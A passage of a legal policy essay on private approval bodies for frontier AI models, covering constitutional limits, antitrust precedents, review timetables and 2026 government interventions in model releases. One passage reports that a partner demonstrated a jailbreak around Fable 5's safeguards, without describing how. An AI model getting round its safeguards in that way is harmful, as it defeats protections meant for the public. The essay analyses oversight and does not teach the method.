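An expelled brokerage also may not survive long enough to benefit from a successful appeal, while Google would survive a delayed launch. A smaller developer with one product and little cash would be much closer to Alpine's position, so a court would probably be more willing to halt a refusal for that developer than for Google, even if both had failed the same test.

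### Who may appoint and remove the body's leaders?

The racing authority appoints its own directors. One racetrack company argued that the directors exercise federal power, so the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint them. Duncan held that the authority is private under the *Lebron* test, so the constitutional rules on appointing officials don't apply to it. The company warned that Congress could then hand all executive power to private corporations. Duncan answered that the nondelegation doctrine prevents this by requiring an agency to stay in charge.

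The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that Duncan asked the wrong question, because anyone with a continuing position and significant federal power is a federal officer, whoever the employer is. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a similar view in a 2007 opinion. Duncan thought that only the Supreme Court could replace *Lebron* with that approach.

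Morgan, the Washington Legal Foundation lawyer who considers FINRA unconstitutional, argues that "the presidency can't be privatized". He writes that the Constitution's framers knew a president would need help but feared giving either the president or Congress complete control over the helpers, so they required most senior officials to go through a process that involves both. The people who write FINRA's rules and examine its members have not gone through that process.

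More supervision would not satisfy Morgan. Even if an agency approved every rule and reviewed every refusal, the government still would not have appointed the body's directors. Congress could let the agency appoint them, but the body would then be governmental, like the PCAOB. Or Congress could limit the body to giving advice. If Morgan is right, no private body may lawfully hold the power to refuse a model, and Sacks's description would fit every body that lawfully held it.

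Courts have mostly rejected the appointments argument so far. The Fifth Circuit did so even though it struck down the racing authority's enforcement powers, and the judge in *Alpine* readily treated FINRA as private. The Washington Legal Foundation is pressing the argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Supreme Court has been expanding the president's control over the executive branch for years, so it would be unwise to design an AI body on the assumption that the argument will fail.

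The latest example is *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose when Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without the cause that the FTC Act required, as Wolters Kluwer's *Supreme Court Preview* explains. Because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas relies on the SRO's board for independence, calling it "beyond presidential removal power".

In a narrow sense he is probably right. The president's removal power covers executive branch officials, and Thomas's board would be private under *Lebron*. But a president can influence a board without dismissing anyone. The supervising agency could veto new members, and with staggered five-year terms, about four-fifths of the seats would come up during a single presidential term. The agency couldn't choose the replacements, but it could keep rejecting candidates until the board proposed someone the White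 House liked.

Thomas also wants only the board to be able to remove its own members. The racing authority has the same rule, and Duncan cited it as one reason the FTC did not really control enforcement. He contrasted it with the SEC, which can remove a FINRA director for cause. The protection that Thomas values most could therefore make the SRO's enforcement powers harder to defend in court. Giving the agency a power like the SEC's, limited to serious misconduct and subject to a hearing, seems a reasonable concession. It would give the president some indirect influence, but much less than a right to dismiss directors at will.

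*Slaughter* may even help a private body legally. Critics complain that nobody elected can be held responsible for what such bodies do. If the head of the supervising agency must answer to the president, and the agency can overrule the body, voters at least know whom to blame. But Thomas hoped the board would offset a supervisor who follows the president's wishes.

### Frazier's dilemma

Frazier argues that a private regulator needs enough government supervision to make its use of public power accountable, but that this supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. In his words, "the constitutional cure threatens the underlying justification" for such a body. In the abstract of his longer paper, posted on Legal Theory Blog, he accepts that the argument for delegating to private experts is serious but calls it "incomplete" because its advocates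 may overlook these barriers.

He is right that legal safety and private freedom conflict, but the conflict is much sharper for some tasks than for others. It is mild for rules, because *Consumers' Research* allows an agency to approve them quickly and without much argument. It hardly arises for voluntary testing. It is somewhat sharper for examinations, since an official may have to authorize each one, though that could take only a few hours.

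The difficult case is when the private body refuses to approve a model. A developer that has spent years and billions of dollars on the model will want somebody in government to examine the evidence properly, and a judge probably will too. The supervising agency then needs people who can tell a sound test from a flawed one, which weakens the case for a private body.

The private body would still be useful, because the agency would need only enough testers to check a few contested refusals a year, while the private body would need enough to examine every frontier model and keep inventing new tests. Appeals courts similarly review trials with far fewer people than it takes to hold them. But a small team of government experts might come to rely on the body's account of its own tests, and the review could satisfy a court without catching many mistakes.

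Frazier would have the government keep more control over more coercive decisions. He wants several private bodies, which could write standards, test models and audit developers. A "hybrid body" might use published criteria to issue provisional certificates or recommend fixes. An agency would make any decision that forces a company to disclose information, punishes it or keeps its model off the market, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for that review, send appeals to a particular federal court and decide whether developers could release a model with temporary safeguards while they waited.

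Frazier's approach and Thomas's are closer than their articles suggest. Both want private experts to do the testing and a government agency to make the final decision on serious sanctions. They differ mostly on who makes the initial decision to refuse a model, which Thomas leaves to the SRO, subject to appeal. Frazier's version is safer under *Alpine* because no private body could keep a model off the market on its own authority. But it requires an official to make the decision that Thomas wants to shelter from politics.

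### The review after day 28

Suppose again that an SRO refuses a model on day 28, two days before its planned launch. If the statute made the refusal binding at once and left the developer to appeal, the case would look much like *Alpine*. The Sixth Circuit might accept such a statute if the agency could suspend the refusal and review it afresh, but the D.C. and Fifth Circuits probably wouldn't.

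A safer statute would have an official from the supervising agency take over almost immediately. None of the proposals includes a timetable, so the times below are estimates for an agency that already has testers and lawyers.

| Step | Who acts | Time needed | Day reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written refusal, with reasons and test records | SRO | Same day | 28 |
| Temporary order holding the release | Agency official | 1 to 2 days | 29 to 30 |
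| Reply to the findings | Developer | 5 days | 34 to 35 |
| Fresh review, with disputed tests repeated | Agency | 10 to 14 days | 44 to 49 |
| Emergency request to lift the refusal | Federal appeals court | 1 to 3 weeks | 51 to 70 |
| Full court review | Federal appeals court | 6 months to a year or more | After the model may be obsolete |

The temporary order matters most legally because it would make the delay an exercise of government authority, though one based on a private report. The official could sign it quickly because it would last only a few weeks. An urgent danger could justify signing it before any hearing, but an agency that signed such orders automatically would invite a legal challenge.

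To dispute a result, a developer's engineers need to know what the testers asked the model and how they scored the answers, but Hassabis wants the questions kept secret. The SRO could show the questions and scoring method to a few people under a strict confidentiality agreement and retire those questions afterwards. For some biological tests, those people would also need security clearances.

This timetable leaves out Thomas's appeal to the SRO's own board, which would add perhaps another week and let the developer's rivals hear the appeal unless the industry members stepped aside. Going directly to the agency would be faster and avoid that problem.

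Even a smooth review would therefore delay the launch by about two to three weeks, or by up to about six if the developer won an emergency court ruling. Congress could shorten the wait by requiring the SRO to decide earlier. If testers had to report by day 14, the agency could finish its review around the planned launch date. But the testers would then have half as long to find a dangerous capability, so developers would probably have to hand over their models sooner.

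The statute also has to say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the refusal stands, a private body keeps the model off the market without a government decision, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement in *Consumers' Research* that an agency approve such decisions. If the refusal lapses, the developer may release a model that failed its tests because the agency was short of staff. Frazier's temporary safeguards offer a compromise. For example, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers, with the dangerous functions switched off until the agency decides.

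## Can the developers run an approval body without any government role?

Developers can run such a body as long as everyone else is free to ignore it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a statute to set up SAFA, have it test their models and promise not to release any that fail. The private nondelegation doctrine wouldn't prevent this. But if a developer releases a model that SAFA refused to approve, SAFA depends on other companies to impose consequences, and American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do for that purpose.

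### What makes a private refusal matter

Members could sign a contract that requires them to submit every frontier model, accept publication of the results and pay a fine for releasing a model that the body hasn't approved. Courts would generally enforce the contract if its terms were lawful. But a member that expects a delay to cost more than the fine has a reason to pay the fine or resign, and the contract doesn't bind developers that never signed it.

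Reputation may give developers a stronger reason to seek approval. Banks and hospitals can't easily test a model for dangerous capabilities themselves, so they and their insurers may insist that the body approve it first.

Cloud providers could do the most damage, because a frontier model needs large data centres to serve many customers. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Google is both a cloud company and a frontier developer. If all three refused to host models that SAFA had not approved, a rival without its own data centres would have few other hosts, and all three could profit from its absence.

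The Supreme Court gave a rough test for this kind of exclusion in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court did not treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because the shop might have been able to compete without the cooperative. It would have been more suspicious if the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete.

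By that test, expulsion from SAFA would prove little on its own. A court would ask how many large customers required SAFA's approval, whether another respected tester could replace it, and whether the developer could still rent enough computing power.

### Boycotts and seals of approval

In the 1930s, designers and makers of women's dresses formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to stop other firms from copying their designs and selling the copies cheaply. Members refused to supply shops that stocked copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals to decide what counted as a copy, and circulated red cards naming the shops to boycott. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, over half of them under threat. The guild also audited its members and fined those that broke its rules.

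In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court called the guild "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for commerce and ran its own courts to punish violations. The guild defended its boycott by arguing that copying was wrong, but the Court held that the boycott would be unjustified even if state law forbade copying. The guild had the opposite problem from the AI body Sacks describes, because it acted like a government without authority from one.

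*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is closer to AI testing. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. It twice refused the seal to a ceramic burner made by Radiant Burners, and gas utilities then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. Radiant claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than some approved ones, that the tests had no objective standards, and that its competitors influenced the results. A lower court had dismissed the case, partly because it thought losing one manufacturer did the public little harm. The Supreme Court revived it without deciding whether the claims were true.

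The legal risk therefore comes more from an agreement to act on a failed test than from the failed test itself. Microsoft would probably be within its rights if it decided on its own that hosting unapproved models was too dangerous. But if SAFA's members and the cloud providers agreed to refuse to host those models, the arrangement would look much more like the one in *Radiant Burners*.

Safety might not be enough of a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. SAFA therefore couldn't simply argue that a race between laboratories is dangerous, although that is a large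 part of why people want such a body. It could argue that common tests help competition by giving buyers better information.

Some antitrust lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so favour competition. That seems plausible for a narrow rule against releasing a model that helps people make pathogens, but the argument is harder to apply to a general slowdown.

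A joint standard can also be too weak. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements. AI developers could face similar legal trouble if they agreed not to exceed SAFA's minimum.

### Hearings and packed votes

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on direct telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to cut the lines and would not tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had a statutory duty to police its members, which might have justified cutting off a dishonest dealer. But it could not use that duty as a defense after denying Silver an explanation and a chance to reply.

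*Northwest Wholesale* later held that the lack of a hearing does not by itself violate antitrust law. It still makes an exclusion harder to defend, but SAFA could easily avoid the problem by giving written reasons and a few days to respond.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how members can misuse a fair-looking procedure. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it was due to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building. Steel companies, which would have faced new competition, recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting. The members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. A jury put one plastic manufacturer's losses at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

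Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law normally permits. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had commercial interests, and no government had given it official authority. The Court saw value in private safety standards that rest on expert judgment, if members with a financial interest can't control the process that produces them. SAFA's founders would have trouble meeting that condition if they voted on a threshold that their own models passed and a rival's did not. They also couldn't excuse a rigged vote on the ground that states might later copy the result into law.

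### Protection in exchange for supervision

In *Silver*, it mattered that the SEC could not review the exchange's decision about an individual dealer, so only an antitrust court could check it. Twelve years later, in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to fixed brokerage commissions because the SEC could review them and had been doing so.

The Court explained what supervision has to involve in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The board was a state agency, but practising dentists held six of its eight seats, and other dentists had elected them. When cheaper competitors began whitening teeth in shopping malls, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them to stop. They did. The board claimed the immunity that states enjoy under antitrust law, and the Court refused it because no disinterested state official had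 supervised the letters. A supervisor must:

- review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure behind it;
- have the power to veto or change the decision;
- actually carry out the review, since a power that nobody uses is not enough;
- have no business of its own in the market.

This is more demanding than the nondelegation rule in *Consumers' Research*, which lets an agency approve a private body's figures as readily as it likes. The dental ruling applies to state schemes, and Congress can write a federal exemption with fewer conditions. But if Congress also made the body's approval compulsory, the nondelegation doctrine would still require federal supervision.

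Informal encouragement from federal officials would not protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices pointed out that officials knew about their scheme. The Supreme Court held that the officials' knowledge, or even their tacit approval, gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorized the officials to grant any.

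The developers can run a body that is independent of the government, but it probably could not safely shut rivals out of the market. This gives some support to Sacks's description, since developers who wanted their body to have real power over non-members would have good reason to seek a government supervisor.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote in his 12 September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that certain safety conversations between competitors would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied on X the next day. In the post, which Townhall reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if their models were so frightening, and to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

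A company can delay its own model without anyone's permission. But pausing alone doesn't help much if each laboratory worries that the others will use its pause to overtake it. An agreement among the laboratories could remove that worry, but it is also the kind of agreement that antitrust law is most likely to forbid.

OpenAI has taken a different position from Anthropic. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not require a waiver, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that Altman reportedly told employees they could not rely on the US government to lead in creating a standards body. Lehane's view is easier to defend if the companies only exchange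 test results than if they agree on who may release a model.

The Justice Department is open to talks but has not promised an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting would get one, and that none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). He was considering updating 2014 guidance that told companies they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was less friendly, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). By 7 October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid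 'Moat-Digging'*).

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. He is probably right about warnings of a new jailbreak, which resemble the cyber threat information in the 2014 guidance. According to Mondaq, discussions about release timing, model capabilities and technical standards carry more antitrust risk, and an approval body deals with all three.

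New guidance would also leave private plaintiffs free to sue. Four consumers did so on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies on executives' public statements. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. The suit concerns the slowdown, not SAFA, but a developer that SAFA refused could bring a similar one.

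Congress may help the developers a little. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold (2026) reported the effort in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. According to Asianet Newsable, the exemption would cover warnings between laboratories, so it would not obviously protect a joint decision to refuse to approve a model.

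### The Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could go further, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a "voluntary agreement" that the president has initiated. Michael Cadenazzi, an assistant secretary of defense, said such agreements let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

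Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes the procedure. The president authorizes an agency to act as sponsor. The agency consults the industry, usually in public meetings, and helps draft the agreement. The agreement can't take effect until the attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds that it serves national defence and that no less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The attorney general then reports on it to Congress and the president every year.

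Trump has used section 708 for munitions and nuclear fuel during his second term, but no one has reported an AI agreement. An agreement on tests for cyber and biological weapons would fit the national-defence requirement fairly well, but one on general release standards would be harder to justify. No published court decision has settled how far the protection extends. An agreement would bind only the companies that joined it, so it could not by itself keep an outsider's model off the market.

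SAFA could seek weaker protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* considers only partly adequate. The act's limits on damages can cover an organization that develops voluntary standards, but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, the organization must also be open, balance its participants' interests and offer appeals.

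| Route | Protection | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary antitrust law | None beyond the usual defences | None |
| Justice Department guidance or letter | Indicates when the department is unlikely to sue; others still can | Officials set out their view |
| Cooperative research act | Courts must weigh the benefits; damages are not tripled | Receives a notice from the organization |
| Defense Production Act | A defence for conduct under the agreement | Starts, approves and monitors the agreement |
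| Federal statute with a supervising agency | Immunity where Congress grants it or a lawsuit would conflict with the statute | Reviews rules and refusals |

### Gadinis's accounting model

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would keep standards and audits outside the government. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that an AI agency would answer to the White House after *Trump v. Slaughter*. He also thinks the laboratories have already built much of what a regulator would demand. They publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release, and Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But the laboratories can't supply independent proof that they followed their own procedures.

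He proposes a written standard and a group of auditors who check each laboratory against it. He takes the idea from accounting, where professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. The committee worked like a club until the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it reformed. In 2001 the founders cut its board's ties to the industry that paid for it, and board members became full-time and left their firms. Securities regulators later gained a veto over who joins the board, but no power over its standards.

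This design is better for independence than anything the companies have announced for SAFA. It also carries less antitrust risk, because auditors who check a developer's procedures don't decide whether a rival may release its model. However, a dangerous model could still reach the public after its developer had followed every procedure.

The accounting model is not purely private. The reform came about because the SEC had something to withhold, and Gadinis himself points out that more than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. American auditors supervised themselves until Congress created the PCAOB. These examples suggest that an AI standard could begin without a statute but would eventually need public backing, at least to make reluctant developers accept the audits.

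### Hollywood's private censor

The closest precedent for private approval before release is Hollywood's Production Code. In 1922 the big studios formed a trade association, now the Motion Picture Association (MPA), partly to prevent government censorship. The association adopted the Code in 1930 to govern how films could treat sex, crime and religion. Enforcement was weak at first because a studio's appeals went to producers from other studios, who tended to side with one another.

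That changed in 1934, when Catholic groups organized boycotts of films they considered immoral. The association created a review office under Joseph Breen, and approval then worked in four steps:

1. A studio sent Breen's office the script, and his staff asked for changes.
2. The studio made the film and submitted the finished version.
3. If the office approved it, the film received a numbered certificate.
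4. A member that released a film without one faced a $25,000 fine. It could appeal to the association's board in New York.

The fine was small compared with the budget of a major film, and control over cinemas mattered more. According to the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the five largest studios had interests in only about 17 percent of American cinemas, but the industry's leading companies were affiliated with at least 70 percent of the first-run cinemas in large cities. A film without a certificate could still be shown, but rarely in the most profitable cinemas.

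In 1946, Howard Hughes sued the association under antitrust law after it withdrew its certificate from *The Outlaw* because of his advertisements for the film. A federal judge refused to block the withdrawal. Hughes showed the film anyway and made a lot of money, but few independent producers could have afforded to release a film without a certificate.

The *Paramount* case led the studios to sell their cinemas. In 1953, United Artists released Otto Preminger's *The Moon Is Blue* without a certificate, and it was a hit. Other uncertified films followed, and in 1968 the association replaced the Code with age ratings. Antitrust law, television, foreign films and changing tastes all weakened the Code. After the studios sold their cinemas, Breen's successors could still refuse a certificate, but they had lost their main way of enforcing a refusal.

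Cloud providers could make SAFA's certificate nearly compulsory without any statute by requiring it of developers, much as cinemas required the Production Code seal for films. If a few large providers did not require it, a determined developer could release a model without the certificate, as Preminger released films without the seal.

### When the law borrows a private rating

Governments soon wanted to use the new film ratings. Kenosha, Wisconsin, used them in an ordinance to restrict which films minors could see. In *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha* (1970), a federal court blocked the ordinance because it left that decision to a private association. The city conceded that it didn't know what standards the association used, if any.

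In *MPAA v. Specter*, decided the same year, the association itself sued to stop Pennsylvania from giving its ratings legal force. The state had made it an offence to show unsuitable previews alongside films recommended for families or children. A federal court struck the law down because it was too vague and violated free speech.

Both rulings came from trial courts and dealt with films, which the First Amendment clearly protects, so they may be less persuasive for AI. The courts' objection to unknown standards applies to AI more easily. If Congress banned every model that SAFA refused, and SAFA kept both its tests and its pass marks secret, a developer could break the law without being able to find out what it required. SAFA could more easily defend keeping only the test questions secret.

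A statute can still use privately written standards. American cities routinely enforce private electrical codes, but they first adopt the text as their own law. When a federal agency writes a private standard into its regulations, it must name a specific edition, and later revisions don't apply until the agency adopts them. An AI law could treat SAFA's benchmarks the same way. Giving legal force to whatever SAFA decides about each future model would be much riskier.

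A **procurement rule** gives the government more freedom, because it would be choosing only what it buys, not what others may sell. In 1995 a federal court let Kenosha's schools keep *Schindler's List* out of the classroom because of its R rating, since a school may use the ratings as a reasonable guide to its own teaching material. A federal department could probably prefer SAFA-approved models on similar grounds. Its legal position would be stronger if it also accepted equivalent evidence from other testers, particularly if SAFA's members were bidding for the contract.

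Under a **liability shield** like the one in SB 813, people harmed by an approved model would lose some of their rights to sue because of a private decision they had no part in. The legislature could reduce that problem by defining the protection itself and letting courts disregard an approval based on false or incomplete tests. If a state tied the shield to a body run by competing developers, a developer refused approval could sue the members. Under the dental case, they would have no immunity unless disinterested state officials had actually reviewed the refusal.

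## Does a voluntary review stay voluntary when the government wants it?

Officials can sometimes influence a release without a statute by asking the developer. The Trump administration intervened in releases three times between April and June 2026 and relied on a binding order only once.

### What the law required and what the companies did

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What the law required of the developer | What the developer did |
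|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of April | Asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos | Nothing | Apparently complied |
| 2 June | Invited developers to share their most capable models before release | Nothing | Could join or stay out |
| 12 June | Demanded a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No access for foreign persons without a licence | Disabled both models for everyone |
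| 26 June | Exempted trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5 | A licence for other foreign access, and for Fable 5 | Reopened Mythos 5 to approved US organizations |
| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing that either side has cited | Released it to a small group of partners |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls on both Anthropic models | No licence | Restored Fable 5 the next day |

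Anthropic had announced Mythos on 7 April and kept it from the general public because it was so good at attacking software. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives two reasons for the White House's request. Officials feared that the wrong people would get access to the model's cyber abilities, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers while still serving the government. The second reason concerned the government's needs as a customer more than public safety.

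Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but it was already on bad terms with the administration. It had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with it, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic has filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

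*The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes an earlier draft of the June executive order that would have let developers share models up to 90 days before release. The White House cancelled the signing on 21 May after objections from Silicon Valley, which Sacks helped to convey by phone.

Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models.

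That disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue an official who ignored the disclaimer.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)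 called the shutdown the "net effect" of the order, which seems fair.

The letter's legality is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

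The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic may not have "released" any technology to someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt, because that person never sees the model's weights or source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, finding its legal theory at least plausible on its face, but he too doubted that remote use counts as an export. He was a law professor at the time and has since joined Anthropic, according to Lawfare.

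Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

Before Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Mythos 5 would stay with approved American organizations. Commerce therefore replaced a legal restriction with a private agreement, and other developers can't easily tell what they would have to offer in the same position.

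OpenAI never received a public order. It showed the government GPT-5.6 Sol before launch and, "at their request", released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but said it agreed because a limited launch offered the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" (Fortune, 2026).

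### Ball's argument and the administration's account

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, had called the Mythos request "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". When Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that its voluntary programme was really involuntary licensing. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he explained why he thought the next few weeks had proved him right.

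Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a licence. Without a safety standard, he argued, officials would answer "no" whenever a laboratory asked to publicly release a model as capable as Mythos. He doubted they could write a good one soon, partly because the administration had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him. Delay is expensive because developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release. Ball did agree with the administration that the risks were serious and required a response.

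Ball was wrong about the constant "no", at least for Fable 5. Commerce let the model return within days of his essay, without publishing a standard. But Lutnick's wording supports Ball's broader argument. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes a post in which Lutnick said Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

The administration describes the June shutdown as an emergency measure. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was and says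 the government gave it only verbal evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said that "it wasn't based on a phone call" and that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. Since the government hasn't published its assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified such a sudden shutdown.

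A voluntary programme that penalises developers for staying out is close to a compulsory one. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order (S&P Global, 2026).

Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council read the order as avoiding even a "pseudo-regulatory framework" (Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*). Her reading fits the order's text, but she gave it before Commerce acted, and what officials did afterwards fits Ball's reading.

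"Licensing" describes the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol fairly well if officials did approve each customer. It fits Fable 5 less well, because a licence normally gives its holder some security, and government review gave Anthropic none. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, yet it went offline within 24 hours of a company's complaint.

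The shutdown also complicates Sacks's case against a FINRA for AI. He defended the shutdown in June, then in August attacked the idea of a body that approves models. He could consistently accept emergency recalls while opposing routine approval. But the June events show that officials may control releases even when no approval body exists, so rejecting such a body wouldn't necessarily leave developers free to decide for themselves.

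Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and then invited several large developers to a briefing, according to Semafor. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A smaller developer might therefore have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

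### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
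2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

None of these gives anyone the power to stop a release. If an auditor reported that a developer's controls had failed, the developer could still launch its model without breaking the accord, as long as the board committee made sure the controls were fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or test method, so two favorable audits might have examined quite different things.

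The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the accord as a turn away from the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June. But the accord did not legally replace anything, and Commerce still had the powers it had used against Anthropic.

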